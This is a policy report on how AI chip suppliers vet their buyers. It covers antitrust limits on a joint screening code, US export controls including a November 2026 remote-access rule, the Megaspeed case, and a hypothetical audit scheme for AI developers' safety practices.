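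Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, also thinks companies have more room for joint safety work than you might conclude from the argument over a waiver (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). This is probably true of sharing test methods or accident reports, but it is less plausible for an agreement to slow down.

Organizations that rely on a narrow exemption can still be sued over whether they qualify for it. After the 1993 ruling on financial aid, Congress let universities cooperate if they admitted students without regard to their ability to pay. In 2022 former students sued a group of leading universities, claiming that some had considered applicants' wealth and so didn't qualify. Most of the universities settled, for more than $280 million in total. A waiver for "safety conversations" could lead to similar disputes over which conversations were about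 safety.

In November Amodei instead proposed legislation, including requirements for risk assessments and outside testing, and limits on how fast AI can improve itself. If Congress passed such a law, companies would have to slow down whether or not their rivals agreed, and most of the antitrust problem would disappear.

### Four versions of a chip code

The legal risk of a joint code for AI chips depends heavily on what the suppliers agree to do, which could be anything from keeping a shared file of facts to limiting sales.

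Sharing facts about buyers is the safest form of cooperation. Suppliers could pool ownership records, delivery addresses and known cases of smuggling, while each decides separately how to respond. The best precedent is a 1925 Supreme Court case about cement. Builders had been ordering all the cement for one job from each of several manufacturers, then keeping the surplus if prices rose. The manufacturers' association investigated these orders and shared its findings, along with lists of customers who were late in paying. The Court found no violation because the members had not agreed on whom to supply.

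Chip buyers could also hide an excessive order by splitting it among suppliers. Suppose a data centre has 10 megawatts of power for chips that each use 1.4 kilowatts, enough for about 7,000. If its owner orders 5,000 from each of three suppliers, each order looks plausible, but the total exceeds the data centre's capacity by nearly 8,000 chips. Suppliers shouldn't show each other those orders, because quantities and customer names would help them divide the market. An independent body could add up the orders and report only that the total is too high. It should also hide which supplier asked about a buyer, since rivals could infer that the supplier is preparing a quote.

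A common minimum standard carries moderate risk if each supplier still makes its own decisions. Courts have generally accepted such standards when an association gives its opinion and doesn't force anyone to act on it. Requiring every member to refuse buyers who score below 60 is close to a blacklist because it determines who gets chips, while requiring members to identify a buyer's owners and visit the site concerns how they check buyers. The FTC's case against the advertising agencies suggests that current officials may challenge a shared minimum even when members keep some freedom. Outside experts and buyers should therefore help write the standard, and small suppliers must be able to meet it.

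A joint blacklist is legally dangerous because it closely resembles the dress designers' boycott, and it could be illegal even if the suppliers proved that the buyers had broken the law. Suppliers could argue that the rule of reason should apply, because they would be refusing buyers to prevent harm and not to weaken a competitor. That argument is respectable, but it is weaker if a refused buyer competes with a member, as a cloud company might when a chip supplier also rents out computing power. Giving buyers a right of appeal would make the list fairer, but it wouldn't make it lawful.

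Punishing members who break the code adds to the legal risk. The worked example suggests that a code needs penalties, but fining a member for supplying a blacklisted buyer is what the Guild did. Members could more safely expel a supplier for skipping the required checks, whoever its customers were. But a supplier could complete every check and still sell to a buyer that failed them, so this penalty would deter cheating less than one for the sale itself.

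An agreed cap on sales is almost certainly illegal. Courts treat an agreement between rivals to sell less like price fixing, and the Justice Department can prosecute it as a crime and seek prison sentences for the people involved. Arguing that the cap improves safety would not be a defence. A cap could also raise prices enough to increase every supplier's profits, as in the coal example, so outsiders would have good reason to doubt the motive. Suppliers that want a limit on total sales need the government to impose it.

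### The larger the market share, the greater the risk

Under the rule of reason, a code whose members hold 20% of the market is hard to challenge, because a buyer they refuse can go to suppliers of the other 80%, but this also means the code barely protects anyone. If members hold 95%, a refused buyer has few other suppliers, and a court is far more likely to find that the buyer has lost access to what it needs to compete. One company already sells most AI chips, so the members of any code that includes it would have a great deal of market power. Market share matters much less for an agreed cap, which is illegal even between small rivals.

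A dominant supplier has less need for an agreement, because a buyer it refuses has few alternatives. Section 1 does not apply when it acts alone, and American law rarely forces even a monopolist to deal with a particular customer, unless the refusal is a way of keeping its monopoly. European law is stricter about dominant firms. The toolmaker Hilti claimed that it restricted sales of cartridges for its nail guns because competitors' nails were unsafe. In 1991 an EU court replied that a dominant company should not act on its own initiative against products it considers dangerous, when public authorities exist to enforce safety laws. Hilti was trying to keep out rival nails, so a chip supplier worried about a weapons programme would have a more sympathetic case, but it would still be safer if it could base each refusal on a law or an official warning.

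## How AI chip suppliers vet their buyers today

Chip suppliers can already base many of their refusals on law. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, and it has extended these export controls several times, most recently in November 2026. Suppliers vet buyers mostly to avoid violating them, so they check where a buyer is headquartered, who owns it and whether it might pass the chips on.

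### Who sells to whom

Nvidia is by far the largest supplier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia's chips made up more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's made up much of the rest. China's Huawei and AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, had much smaller shares. Google and Amazon mostly use their chips themselves or rent them out, so Nvidia's share of the chips that outsiders can buy is probably well above 60%.

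| Designer | Main manufacturer | How users get the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | TSMC | Through server makers and cloud firms |
| AMD | TSMC | Through server makers and cloud firms |
| Google, with Broadcom and others | TSMC | Mostly by renting them from Google |
| Amazon, with Marvell and others | TSMC | By renting them from Amazon |
| Huawei | SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer | From Huawei or Chinese cloud firms |

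Firms that help design AI chips can also sell them. In 2025 Broadcom took $21 billion in orders from the AI company Anthropic for racks of Google's chips.

Every company in the table except Huawei depends on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC for chips. But TSMC deals with chip designers and usually can't tell whose data centre a chip will end up in.

There are also other companies between Nvidia and the users of its chips. Nvidia relies on companies such as Supermicro and Dell to build servers around its chips and sell them to data-centre operators, directly or through intermediaries, according to Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025). Some of those operators then rent the chips to other companies. If a server maker sells to a distributor, which sells to a cloud firm with 200 customers, Nvidia would need records from all three companies to know who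 is using its chips.

Nvidia has therefore left some of the checking to server makers. Fortune cites a December 2024 report that Nvidia asked Supermicro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia and confirm that the customers still had their servers. Such checks work only if the server makers are reliable. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of Supermicro with masterminding a $2.5 billion scheme to send its servers to China through a sham company, according to Fortune (2026). He has pleaded not guilty.

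### Eleven red flags, none about AI safety

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, gave suppliers a list of 11 red flags in *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). One flag is that a buyer bought no advanced chips before October 2022, or has bought far more since. Several concern addresses, such as a delivery address that is a law office or is close to a company on a US blacklist. Others apply when a data centre operator cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space for the chips, or when an operator that rents out computing power cannot confirm that its users are headquartered outside China.

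BIS also recommends that suppliers check when a new customer was incorporated, trace its owners and get a signed statement of what it will do with the chips. It advises them to visit the data centre or send an independent auditor, and to look harder at sites of 10 megawatts or more. These are ordinary KYC checks, and many depend on the buyer's own word. The checks on infrastructure are probably among the most useful, because a dishonest buyer can't easily fake a power supply.

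The harmful uses the guidance names are weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, on behalf of China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It does not cover how a buyer tests its AI models for dangerous abilities, protects them from theft or stops its own customers from misusing them. No chip supplier is publicly known to check buyers' AI safety practices voluntarily, so an American company with no safety staff could pass every check. A laboratory in China would need a licence regardless of its safety practices.

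### A government list of chip designers

A chip manufacturer may know little about its customers. In 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made part in one of Huawei's AI processors, although US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC had apparently made the part for another Chinese designer, Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei.

In January 2025 BIS responded with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule on foundries, the factories that make chips for other firms. Foundries and packaging firms now have to presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip. They can overcome the presumption if the US government has approved the chip's designer, or if the designer counts as "authorised". Otherwise, they generally need a trusted firm to confirm that the finished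 chip is too simple to be a powerful AI chip, for example because it has fewer than 30 billion transistors (Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion).

Authorised status is meant for designers from friendly countries whose applications BIS is still considering. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures* explains that since 13 April 2026 the status has lasted only 180 days from the date of the application, so a designer that BIS has not approved by then loses it. Working with authorised designers also means extra due diligence and quarterly reports, which gives a foundry good reason to prefer approved ones.

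The approved list is a form of shared vetting, because the government checks a designer once and every foundry can use the result. Designers apply directly to the government, so foundries don't have to make an agreement with each other or share their customer lists. Having to share customer lists was an obstacle to a common list for DNA suppliers. But the approved list covers the companies that design chips, and a foundry still doesn't learn who will use the chips.

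### Megaspeed and the limits of a supplier's own checks

The best-known test case for Nvidia's own vetting is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, reports that Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025 and has a complex network of owners who may have ties to China.

Some of the warning signs were in public records. ABC News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026) reports that Megaspeed began as the overseas arm of a Chinese video game developer. In March 2023 it changed its name, and all its shares went to a British Virgin Islands company named after Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman. By November she was no longer a director, and an entity owned by a Singaporean businessman held the shares. Megaspeed's assets then grew about 90-fold in a year, to almost $3 billion.

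The recommended check on a company's incorporation date would have missed this, because Megaspeed dates from 2015. A check on its owners would have raised more questions, but the ownership information might have been out of date or incomplete. In May 2026 the short seller Culper Research quoted an employee as saying that Alice Huang was "actually still our boss" after she had left the board, which Megaspeed says she did in August 2025. Short sellers profit when share prices fall, so this claim needs some caution.

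In October 2025 The New York Times' *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed helped Chinese companies get around export controls. Nvidia replied that it had made its own inquiry and had spoken to the US government, according to Newsio. Earlier in 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told reporters that buyers "monitor themselves very carefully", a remark that two senators later held against him (Senator Banks's office, 2026).

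In November 2025 Nvidia said its visits had confirmed that Megaspeed's chips "are where they are supposed to be". The next month Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia had seen at Megaspeed's data centres (headline in Ben's Bites, *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*). According to an account on MEXC's website, Nvidia's staff had seen only a few thousand of the newer Blackwell chips at those sites. An Nvidia official said the company had also inspected warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but wouldn't say whether the chips in the warehouses accounted for the difference. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips and would visit again.

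Even a complete count of the servers could have shown only whether chips had left the building. Location verification, which the industry has opposed as a legal requirement, could show the same thing. Neither method reveals who is using the chips over the internet. At the time, renting computing power to a Chinese company was mostly legal, but shipping the chips to China without a licence was not. An inspector also can't discover a hidden Chinese parent company by counting servers. Such a parent could have made the sales illegal, because the controls apply to a buyer's ultimate headquarters as well as its address.

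Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and told the Associated Press that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and that the claims about it lack verifiable evidence. It says it has cooperated with BIS inspections, and it has hired outside lawyers to investigate. Singapore began its own investigation in February 2025, which included examining possible false declarations about server purchases. The authorities suspected that Alice Huang had given inaccurate information to downplay her role, but did not find enough evidence that she had committed a crime, according to ABC News. No authority appears to have publicly found that Megaspeed moved chips illegally.

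Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, whom some US officials reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. The attorney general said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about that suspicion, and Beijing rejected the allegation. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the board had heard from senior US officials and was confident his return posed no national security risk. President Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Jensen Huang, but wanted Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of export compliance.

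Even if every allegation in the affair proved false, there would still be a problem with suppliers vetting their own customers. The people who decide whether to approve a buyer work for a company that profits from the sale, and they may know the buyer personally. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion in deals between the two companies. According to a headline in The Information, her ties to Jensen Huang led to more than $7 billion in chip sales to China. Both figures are allegations, and they may not measure the same thing.

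Nvidia recently formed a National Security and Export Control Committee, whose name suggests a board committee, and is looking for a chief compliance officer, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Both might improve its checks, but neither lets an outsider stop a sale, whereas a failed smelter audit can stop one.

### The rule of November 2026

Days after the resignation, BIS extended the chip controls to cover computing power. It had advised in 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips abroad that it couldn't import. BIS (2026) wants to bring the rules for remote access closer to those for physical shipments.

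Under the new rule, in force since 19 November, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP).

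A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore equivalent to about 760 H200s. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, they would use just over one megawatt, about a tenth of the size at which the 2025 guidance recommended extra scrutiny.

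Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A cloud firm that rents 400 H200s to Chinese companies at one site and 400 at a linked site is over the limit, with a combined total of about 12.6 million. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after buying the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already provided this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

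BIS also extended the licence requirement to chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports the sale. The rule also narrows the ways foundries can clear a chip whose designer is neither approved nor authorised. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change.

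In export law, "knowledge" of a fact includes awareness that it is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A chip supplier therefore can't protect itself by not asking questions, and BIS warned in its 2025 guidance that exporters may not "self-blind". The new rule goes further and calls for "robust due diligence" on customers, including their indirect owners. A supplier that asks sensible questions and gets convincing lies should still have a reasonable defence, so keeping good records helps as well as using good judgment.

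Some buyers must now vet their own customers too. In January 2026 BIS began to consider licences for sales of chips such as the H200 to China. Morgan Lewis's *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) explains that exporters must require the final recipients to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, so that military users and blacklisted companies can't use the chips remotely. The recipient is in a much better position than Nvidia to run these checks, but it also earns rent from the customers it screens, which gives it a reason not to turn them away.

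### Refusing more buyers than the law requires

Nvidia had started to limit Chinese use of its chips before the rule came out. In early November its sales staff told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business had to come from non-Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*. Nvidia doesn't appear to have put this in writing. One cloud provider complained that the requirement would "definitely hurt business", as quoted in Udinmwen's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (2026).

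This screening was unilateral and fairly loose. If the condition applied to computing capacity, a firm with 10,000 H200s could have rented 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the limit in the new rule.

Chip sellers reportedly became much stricter within about a week of the rule taking effect. The Korea Daily's *Nvidia AI chips* (2026) summarises a CNBC report, based on two sources, that sellers were refusing cloud firms that rented any computing power to Chinese businesses. Under this policy, a firm that rents 100 H200s to a Chinese game studio couldn't buy more chips, even though it would be far below the legal limit.

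Sellers may prefer a total ban because it is easier to check. A seller applying the legal limit has to know how much computing power each cloud firm provides to Chinese companies, including subsidiaries, across all its linked sites. With a total ban, the seller only has to know whether the firm provides any, although the firm can still lie. Smelters made a similar choice when they avoided central African ore altogether. The sellers didn't necessarily coordinate, since each faced the same new rule.

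### What a refused sale costs now

The refusals also give some indication of whether AI chips are still scarce. In January 2026 the government was worried enough about supply to make exporters certify that sales to China wouldn't delay American orders or use up foundry capacity, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. By late November some sellers had no buyer for chips meant for overseas data centres with Chinese clients and were looking for other companies to take them, according to The Korea Daily.

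Chips may be scarce overall even if a particular batch, configured for a particular data centre, takes some time to sell. The shortage therefore seems to have eased for at least some chips, but there isn't enough evidence to say that it has ended, and the newest models are probably still the hardest to get.

The cost of refusing an order depends heavily on how quickly another buyer appears. Suppose a seller with a 10% annual cost of capital refuses a $10 million order. If it sells the same chips at the same price 30 days later, it loses about $82,000. If it has to cut the price by 5%, it loses another $500,000. If no other buyer appears and it therefore makes fewer chips, it loses its entire gross profit on the order, which is $7.5 million at a 75% gross margin. The chip market in late 2026 seems closer to the first two cases than to the last, so strict screening is cheaper now than it would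 be in a glut. Nvidia has also already lost most of its direct sales to China.

### Proposals for stronger checks

Researchers had been asking for stricter vetting for several years. In October 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks at cloud providers in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They argued that a cloud provider has more control than a chip seller because it can limit how much computing power a customer gets and cut off access at any time. The government would set a threshold high enough to exempt ordinary customers, and providers would keep records and report high-risk customers. They also wanted the scheme to warn officials of sudden advances in AI, so it concerned safety as well as nationality.

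The Commerce Department proposed a narrower version in January 2024. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large AI models with potentially dangerous uses. The department had not finalised the rule when President Biden left office a year later. The November 2026 rule gives cloud firms abroad a strong reason to find out who their customers are, but only to see whether they are Chinese or from another embargoed country.

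Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist focused on chip sellers. In June 2025 they called for stronger supplier checks in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In a 2023 paper, they had also recommended a chip registry and licences for sales to third countries where smuggling was likely. The government has since adopted the licences for the five added countries and made customer due diligence an explicit duty. It doesn't appear to have created a registry, which would let officials see when one buyer's chips end up with another.

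Congress may go further on cloud access. The Remote Access Security Act has passed the House and is pending in the Senate. Nvidia has reportedly warned that the Act could expose the company, its customers and its distributors to serious legal risk. Morales (2026), in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*, reports that Nvidia has told buyers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients.

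## Could AI chip suppliers keep a joint standard?

Chip suppliers vet their buyers separately, mainly to comply with export controls. Five other codes give some idea of whether suppliers could share that work and also check how safely a buyer develops AI.

| | Smelter audits | Kimberley Process | Equator Principles | DNA screening | Net-zero alliances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the code vets | Sources (smelters) | Sources (rough diamonds) | Customers (borrowers and projects) | Customers and their orders | Emissions of clients and investments |
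| Market concentration | A few hundred smelters, thousands of buyers | De Beers sold about two-thirds of rough diamonds in 2000 | Founders had about 30% of the market, members 75% a year later | Founders had about 80% of capacity, members now have "a majority" | Low, with nearly 150 members in the banking alliance alone |
| Pinch point | The smelter | Export offices, and cutters in India | Banks that arrange shared loans | Weak, because laboratories can buy their own machines | None |
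| Who pays | The smelter | Governments | Mostly the borrower | The supplier | Each member |
| Penalty for members | Loss of a status that many customers require | Expulsion from legal trade | Embarrassment, or removal for not reporting | No clear penalty | None in practice |
| Treatment of outsiders | Many customers avoid them | Members can't trade with them | They must accept the conditions to share a loan with members | Free to sell, except to US federal grantees under the new policy | No restrictions |
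| State backing | US disclosure law and EU recognition, but a Chinese ban | Governments run it | None | A US funding condition | United Nations support, but hostile US states |
| Result | Wide coverage, but smuggled ore got through | Probably less fighting, but a frozen definition | Spread widely, with little evidence of better projects | Large suppliers screen, small ones do so unevenly | Two closed and one dropped its main commitment |

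A smelter that fails its audit can lose customers, and a country expelled from the Kimberley Process loses its legal buyers. Both penalties work because whoever imposes them controls access to a market. Members of the net-zero alliances lost little by leaving, and many of the largest left at the first serious threat.

Codes also seem to do better when an outsider can check compliance. An official can weigh a parcel of diamonds and compare it with the certificate, but nobody could say which sale broke a net-zero target. State backing helps too, although governments can block changes to a code, as they have with the definition of conflict diamonds.

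Five cases can't show which of these conditions matters most. The two codes that vet sources had strong government support from early on, while the three that vet customers had little for most of their existence, so the effects of these two differences can't be separated. A yes-or-no feature with no influence would also have a 1 in 16 chance of perfectly separating the successes from the failures in five cases by coincidence. With seven such features, the chance that at least one does so is about 36% (1 − (15/16)^7).

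### Earlier proposals and the White House accord

Others have already proposed enforcing safety rules through chip sales. Fortune (2023) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, had called for using Nvidia's chips as a chokepoint for American AI rules. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggested that only developers taking part in a government oversight scheme should get the latest chips. These developers would, for example, notify the government before training a frontier model (one of the most capable) and share safety test results.

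Those plans rely on governments. No 2026 proposal has surfaced for chip suppliers to vet their buyers jointly. Grunewald and Fist came fairly close in a 2025 report on smuggling. They proposed that each chip seller plan extra checks, such as auditing its distributors and banning resale by contract, and share the plan confidentially with BIS, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say*. BIS would periodically check that the seller followed its plan, but each seller would still vet its buyers alone.

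Nvidia signed the White House accord of September 2026, along with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) describes the accord's steps, none of which concerns whom Nvidia sells to. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball).

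On 3 December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The accord could still make a joint code cheaper. Five of the signatories train large AI models and need enormous numbers of chips, so suppliers could ask them for the audit reports they will have to commission anyway.

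### One large order, from application to appeal

In this hypothetical code, an independent body publishes a standard and accredits auditors. The standard covers data centres of 10 megawatts or more and the AI developers that use them. BIS recommends extra scrutiny starting at that size. The audited company pays for the audit, suppliers look up the result, and each supplier decides alone whether to sell.

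Suppose an operator in Texas wants 20,000 chips for a new data centre where one developer will train its models. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips need 28 megawatts, so both companies apply for an audit. The operator submits its ownership records, its power contract and a list of its large customers. The developer submits its safety policy, the results of outside tests and a description of how it protects its models from theft.

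The body chooses the auditor and collects the fee, so the developer can't switch to another auditor. The auditor therefore has less reason to be lenient than a smelter's auditor does. If the two audits cost $1 million, the fee adds 0.125% to an $800 million order (20,000 chips at $40,000 each).

After eight weeks the operator passes. The developer fails on one point, because it released two models before outside testers had finished, although it had promised in its own policy to wait. The developer gets 30 days to reply. The body then publishes which part of the standard it failed, but keeps the details confidential.

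Three suppliers now decide without consulting each other. One refuses the order until the developer fixes the problem. Another ships 5,000 chips and makes the rest conditional on a pass. The third is willing to ship all 20,000.

The developer appeals to a panel whose members had no part in the audit. Thirty days later, the panel finds that the auditor had the wrong date for one model but was right about the other. It corrects the record, but it can't order anyone to sell. The developer then finishes the missing tests, pays for a second check of that point alone, and passes after another eight weeks. The process takes about six months. An operator that applied when it started building might lose no time.

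Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to refuse a particular buyer, so the code doesn't require it. The third supplier therefore didn't break the code, and the other members can't punish it. But the published failure makes its sale riskier, because if the developer's model later causes harm, a court or regulator can see that the supplier knew about the problem and shipped anyway.

Suppliers also lose most of their influence once they have delivered the chips, much as banks do once they have paid out a loan. They can keep some of it by delivering in batches, and they also keep some because a large developer will need newer chips within a year or two. A more drastic option, described in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), is a chip that slows down or stops if nobody renews its digital licence. Buyers would probably hate this, because a supplier or a hacker could use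 the licence to shut down an honest data centre.

### What an auditor could check

Several large AI developers publish safety frameworks. These describe dangerous abilities a model might have, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will add if a model gains those abilities. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its framework much more easily than whether its model is safe. But if audits only check that, a developer with a weak framework would pass more easily than one that promised a lot.

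The White House accord has the same problem. Its auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), so a system designed to a low standard would still do well. The minimum standards due in January are also "internal", so each of the six companies could set a different one, and a chip supplier couldn't easily compare the results.

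A joint code would need some requirements that apply to every buyer. For example, it could require a developer to let outsiders test its most capable model before release, protect its models from theft, and report serious incidents within a fixed time. An auditor can find evidence for all of these. The code could borrow from the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for risk assessments and outside evaluations of the most capable models.

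Numerical targets are hard to audit. A code might require developers to spend a certain share of their computing power on safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites an estimate, based on Anthropic's data, that about 6% of research computing went to safety, but the figure relies on best-effort labels for a single week. A developer that had to reach 10% could relabel some existing projects as safety research, since a lot of research makes models both safer and more capable.

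A pass would mean only that the developer followed certain procedures. Its models could still be unsafe, just as a "conformant" smelter may still process smuggled ore. Suppliers and politicians would be tempted to treat a pass as proof of safety.

### A dominant supplier and a hungry rival

Suppliers differ in how much they would gain from breaking a stricter code, under which members promise to refuse unsafe buyers. In the earlier invented example, three equal suppliers together earned 300 a year, including 18 from unsafe buyers, and faced a shared expected loss of 36. Suppose instead that one supplier has 80% of the market, two rivals have 10% each, and the audited companies pay for vetting, so it costs the suppliers nothing.

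| | Supplier with 80% | Supplier with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No code | 240 − 28.8 = 211.2 | 30 − 3.6 = 26.4 |
| Everyone keeps the code | 240 − 14.4 = 225.6 | 30 − 1.8 = 28.2 |
| This supplier secretly serves all unsafe buyers | 225.6 + 18 = 243.6 | 28.2 + 18 = 46.2 |
| Threshold for d^k | 18 / 32.4 ≈ 0.56 | 18 / 19.8 ≈ 0.91 |

Cheating raises the large supplier's income by 8% and the small one's by 64%. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the large supplier keeps the code even if the others need five years to catch it cheating. The small one cheats unless the others can catch it within about 11 months.

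AMD or a start-up probably couldn't serve every buyer that Nvidia turned away, because it would need more manufacturing capacity from TSMC and many of those buyers would have to rewrite their software. If the small supplier could win only a tenth of the unsafe business, the threshold would fall to 0.5 and the code could survive six years of undetected cheating. A data centre with tens of thousands of chips is also hard to hide for that long.

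The large supplier has a different reason to stay out. It can get much of the benefit by screening alone. If it refuses its unsafe buyers and its rivals pick up none of them, it earns about 219.8, and joining a code would add less than 3% to that. Screening alone still beats no screening as long as rivals pick up less than three-eighths of the refused business.

All this assumes that a disaster would hurt chip suppliers. After Bhopal, investors marked down other chemical companies, but if an AI model caused a disaster, people might blame only its developer. Harsher regulation is probably the bigger threat to suppliers. In March 2026, US officials drafted a rule that would have required approval for almost all AI chip exports, according to *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). The rule that took effect in November is much narrower.

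De Beers backed diamond certification partly because it had the most to lose, and Nvidia is in a similar position. But De Beers could certify its own stones cheaply, whereas Nvidia would have to turn away customers. Nvidia has also had some success opposing rules rather than pre-empting them. When the Biden administration proposed caps on chip sales to most of the world in January 2025, an Nvidia executive said the company looked forward to Trump's return (Dangor 2025, *Nvidia exec says the AI chipmaker ‘looks forward’ to Trump’s return*).

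### Cloud firms that would audit themselves

Google and Amazon also develop AI, and a code that covers only chip sales would miss most of the chips they design, because nobody sells them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI company shouldn't escape oversight by treating its computing as an internal matter. The independent body would therefore have to audit Google's AI work as it does everyone else's, although only Google could withhold its chips if it failed the audit.

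A failed audit might still matter to Google's customers and investors, or to Nvidia, which sells Google other chips. Google also supplies Anthropic, a rival AI developer, so it shouldn't judge whether Anthropic is safe. An independent auditor resolves this conflict of interest reasonably well.

Cloud firms could be more useful for enforcing the standard against their other customers. Heim and colleagues write that cloud firms could secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do, and cut off those that break the rules. A cloud firm can often tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer is training a model or just running one, and how much computing power it uses. It can't tell whether the customer ran a particular safety test unless it sees the customer's code and data, so it couldn't replace the auditor.

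*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how audits of computing power would work. The cloud firm would multiply the number of chips a customer uses by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed in use and the running time in seconds. It would report each customer's total twice a year to BIS or an accredited auditor. For example, 10,000 H200 chips running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed for 60 days perform about 2 × 10^25 operations, twice the level at which EU law presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

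A customer that split this work equally among three cloud firms would stay below the EU level at each. According to the proposal, cloud firms would therefore probably have to share information. They too would need an independent body for this, since they compete and their customers' usage is commercially sensitive.

### Huawei and other suppliers out of reach

Huawei wouldn't join an American-led code, and American officials wouldn't want Huawei to see who buys Nvidia's chips. As an outsider, Huawei could sell to any buyer that the members refused. A code can survive an outsider if the outsider is small enough. In the original example, that meant it restored no more than five-twelfths of the expected loss.

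Huawei is probably below that level for buyers outside China currently, because it has far fewer chips to offer than Nvidia and European developers would have to adapt their software to its chips. But each refused buyer that turns to Huawei gives it income and experience, so a strict code would slowly make Huawei, as a supplier outside the code, better able to undermine it.

Refused buyers can also rent chips in another country or use ones they already own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats this as the main weakness of enforcement by cloud firms. Heim and colleagues want many countries to adopt the same oversight so that developers can't move to the country with the weakest rules. Chip suppliers could help a little, because they have customers all over the world and their contracts can apply across borders more easily than a national law can.

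### Would TSMC or the memory makers be a better pinch point?

A code adopted by TSMC alone would cover the chips of every major designer except Huawei, including those that Google and Amazon use themselves. But TSMC would have to impose conditions on some of its largest customers. It also has no contact with the companies that use the chips, so it would have to make each designer promise to sell only to audited buyers, and then check that it did.

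Even identifying the designer can be difficult. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, wrote that Huawei had obtained millions of chip parts from TSMC through Sophgo. Sophgo denies any business relationship with Huawei. According to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, the administration had announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule on foundries. Moolenaar complained that this had left TSMC's duties unclear.

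AI chips also need large amounts of fast memory, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. They sell it to chip companies, so they are no closer to the final user than TSMC. An agreement among them would attract suspicion, because Samsung and Hynix (now SK Hynix) pleaded guilty in 2005 to fixing memory prices.

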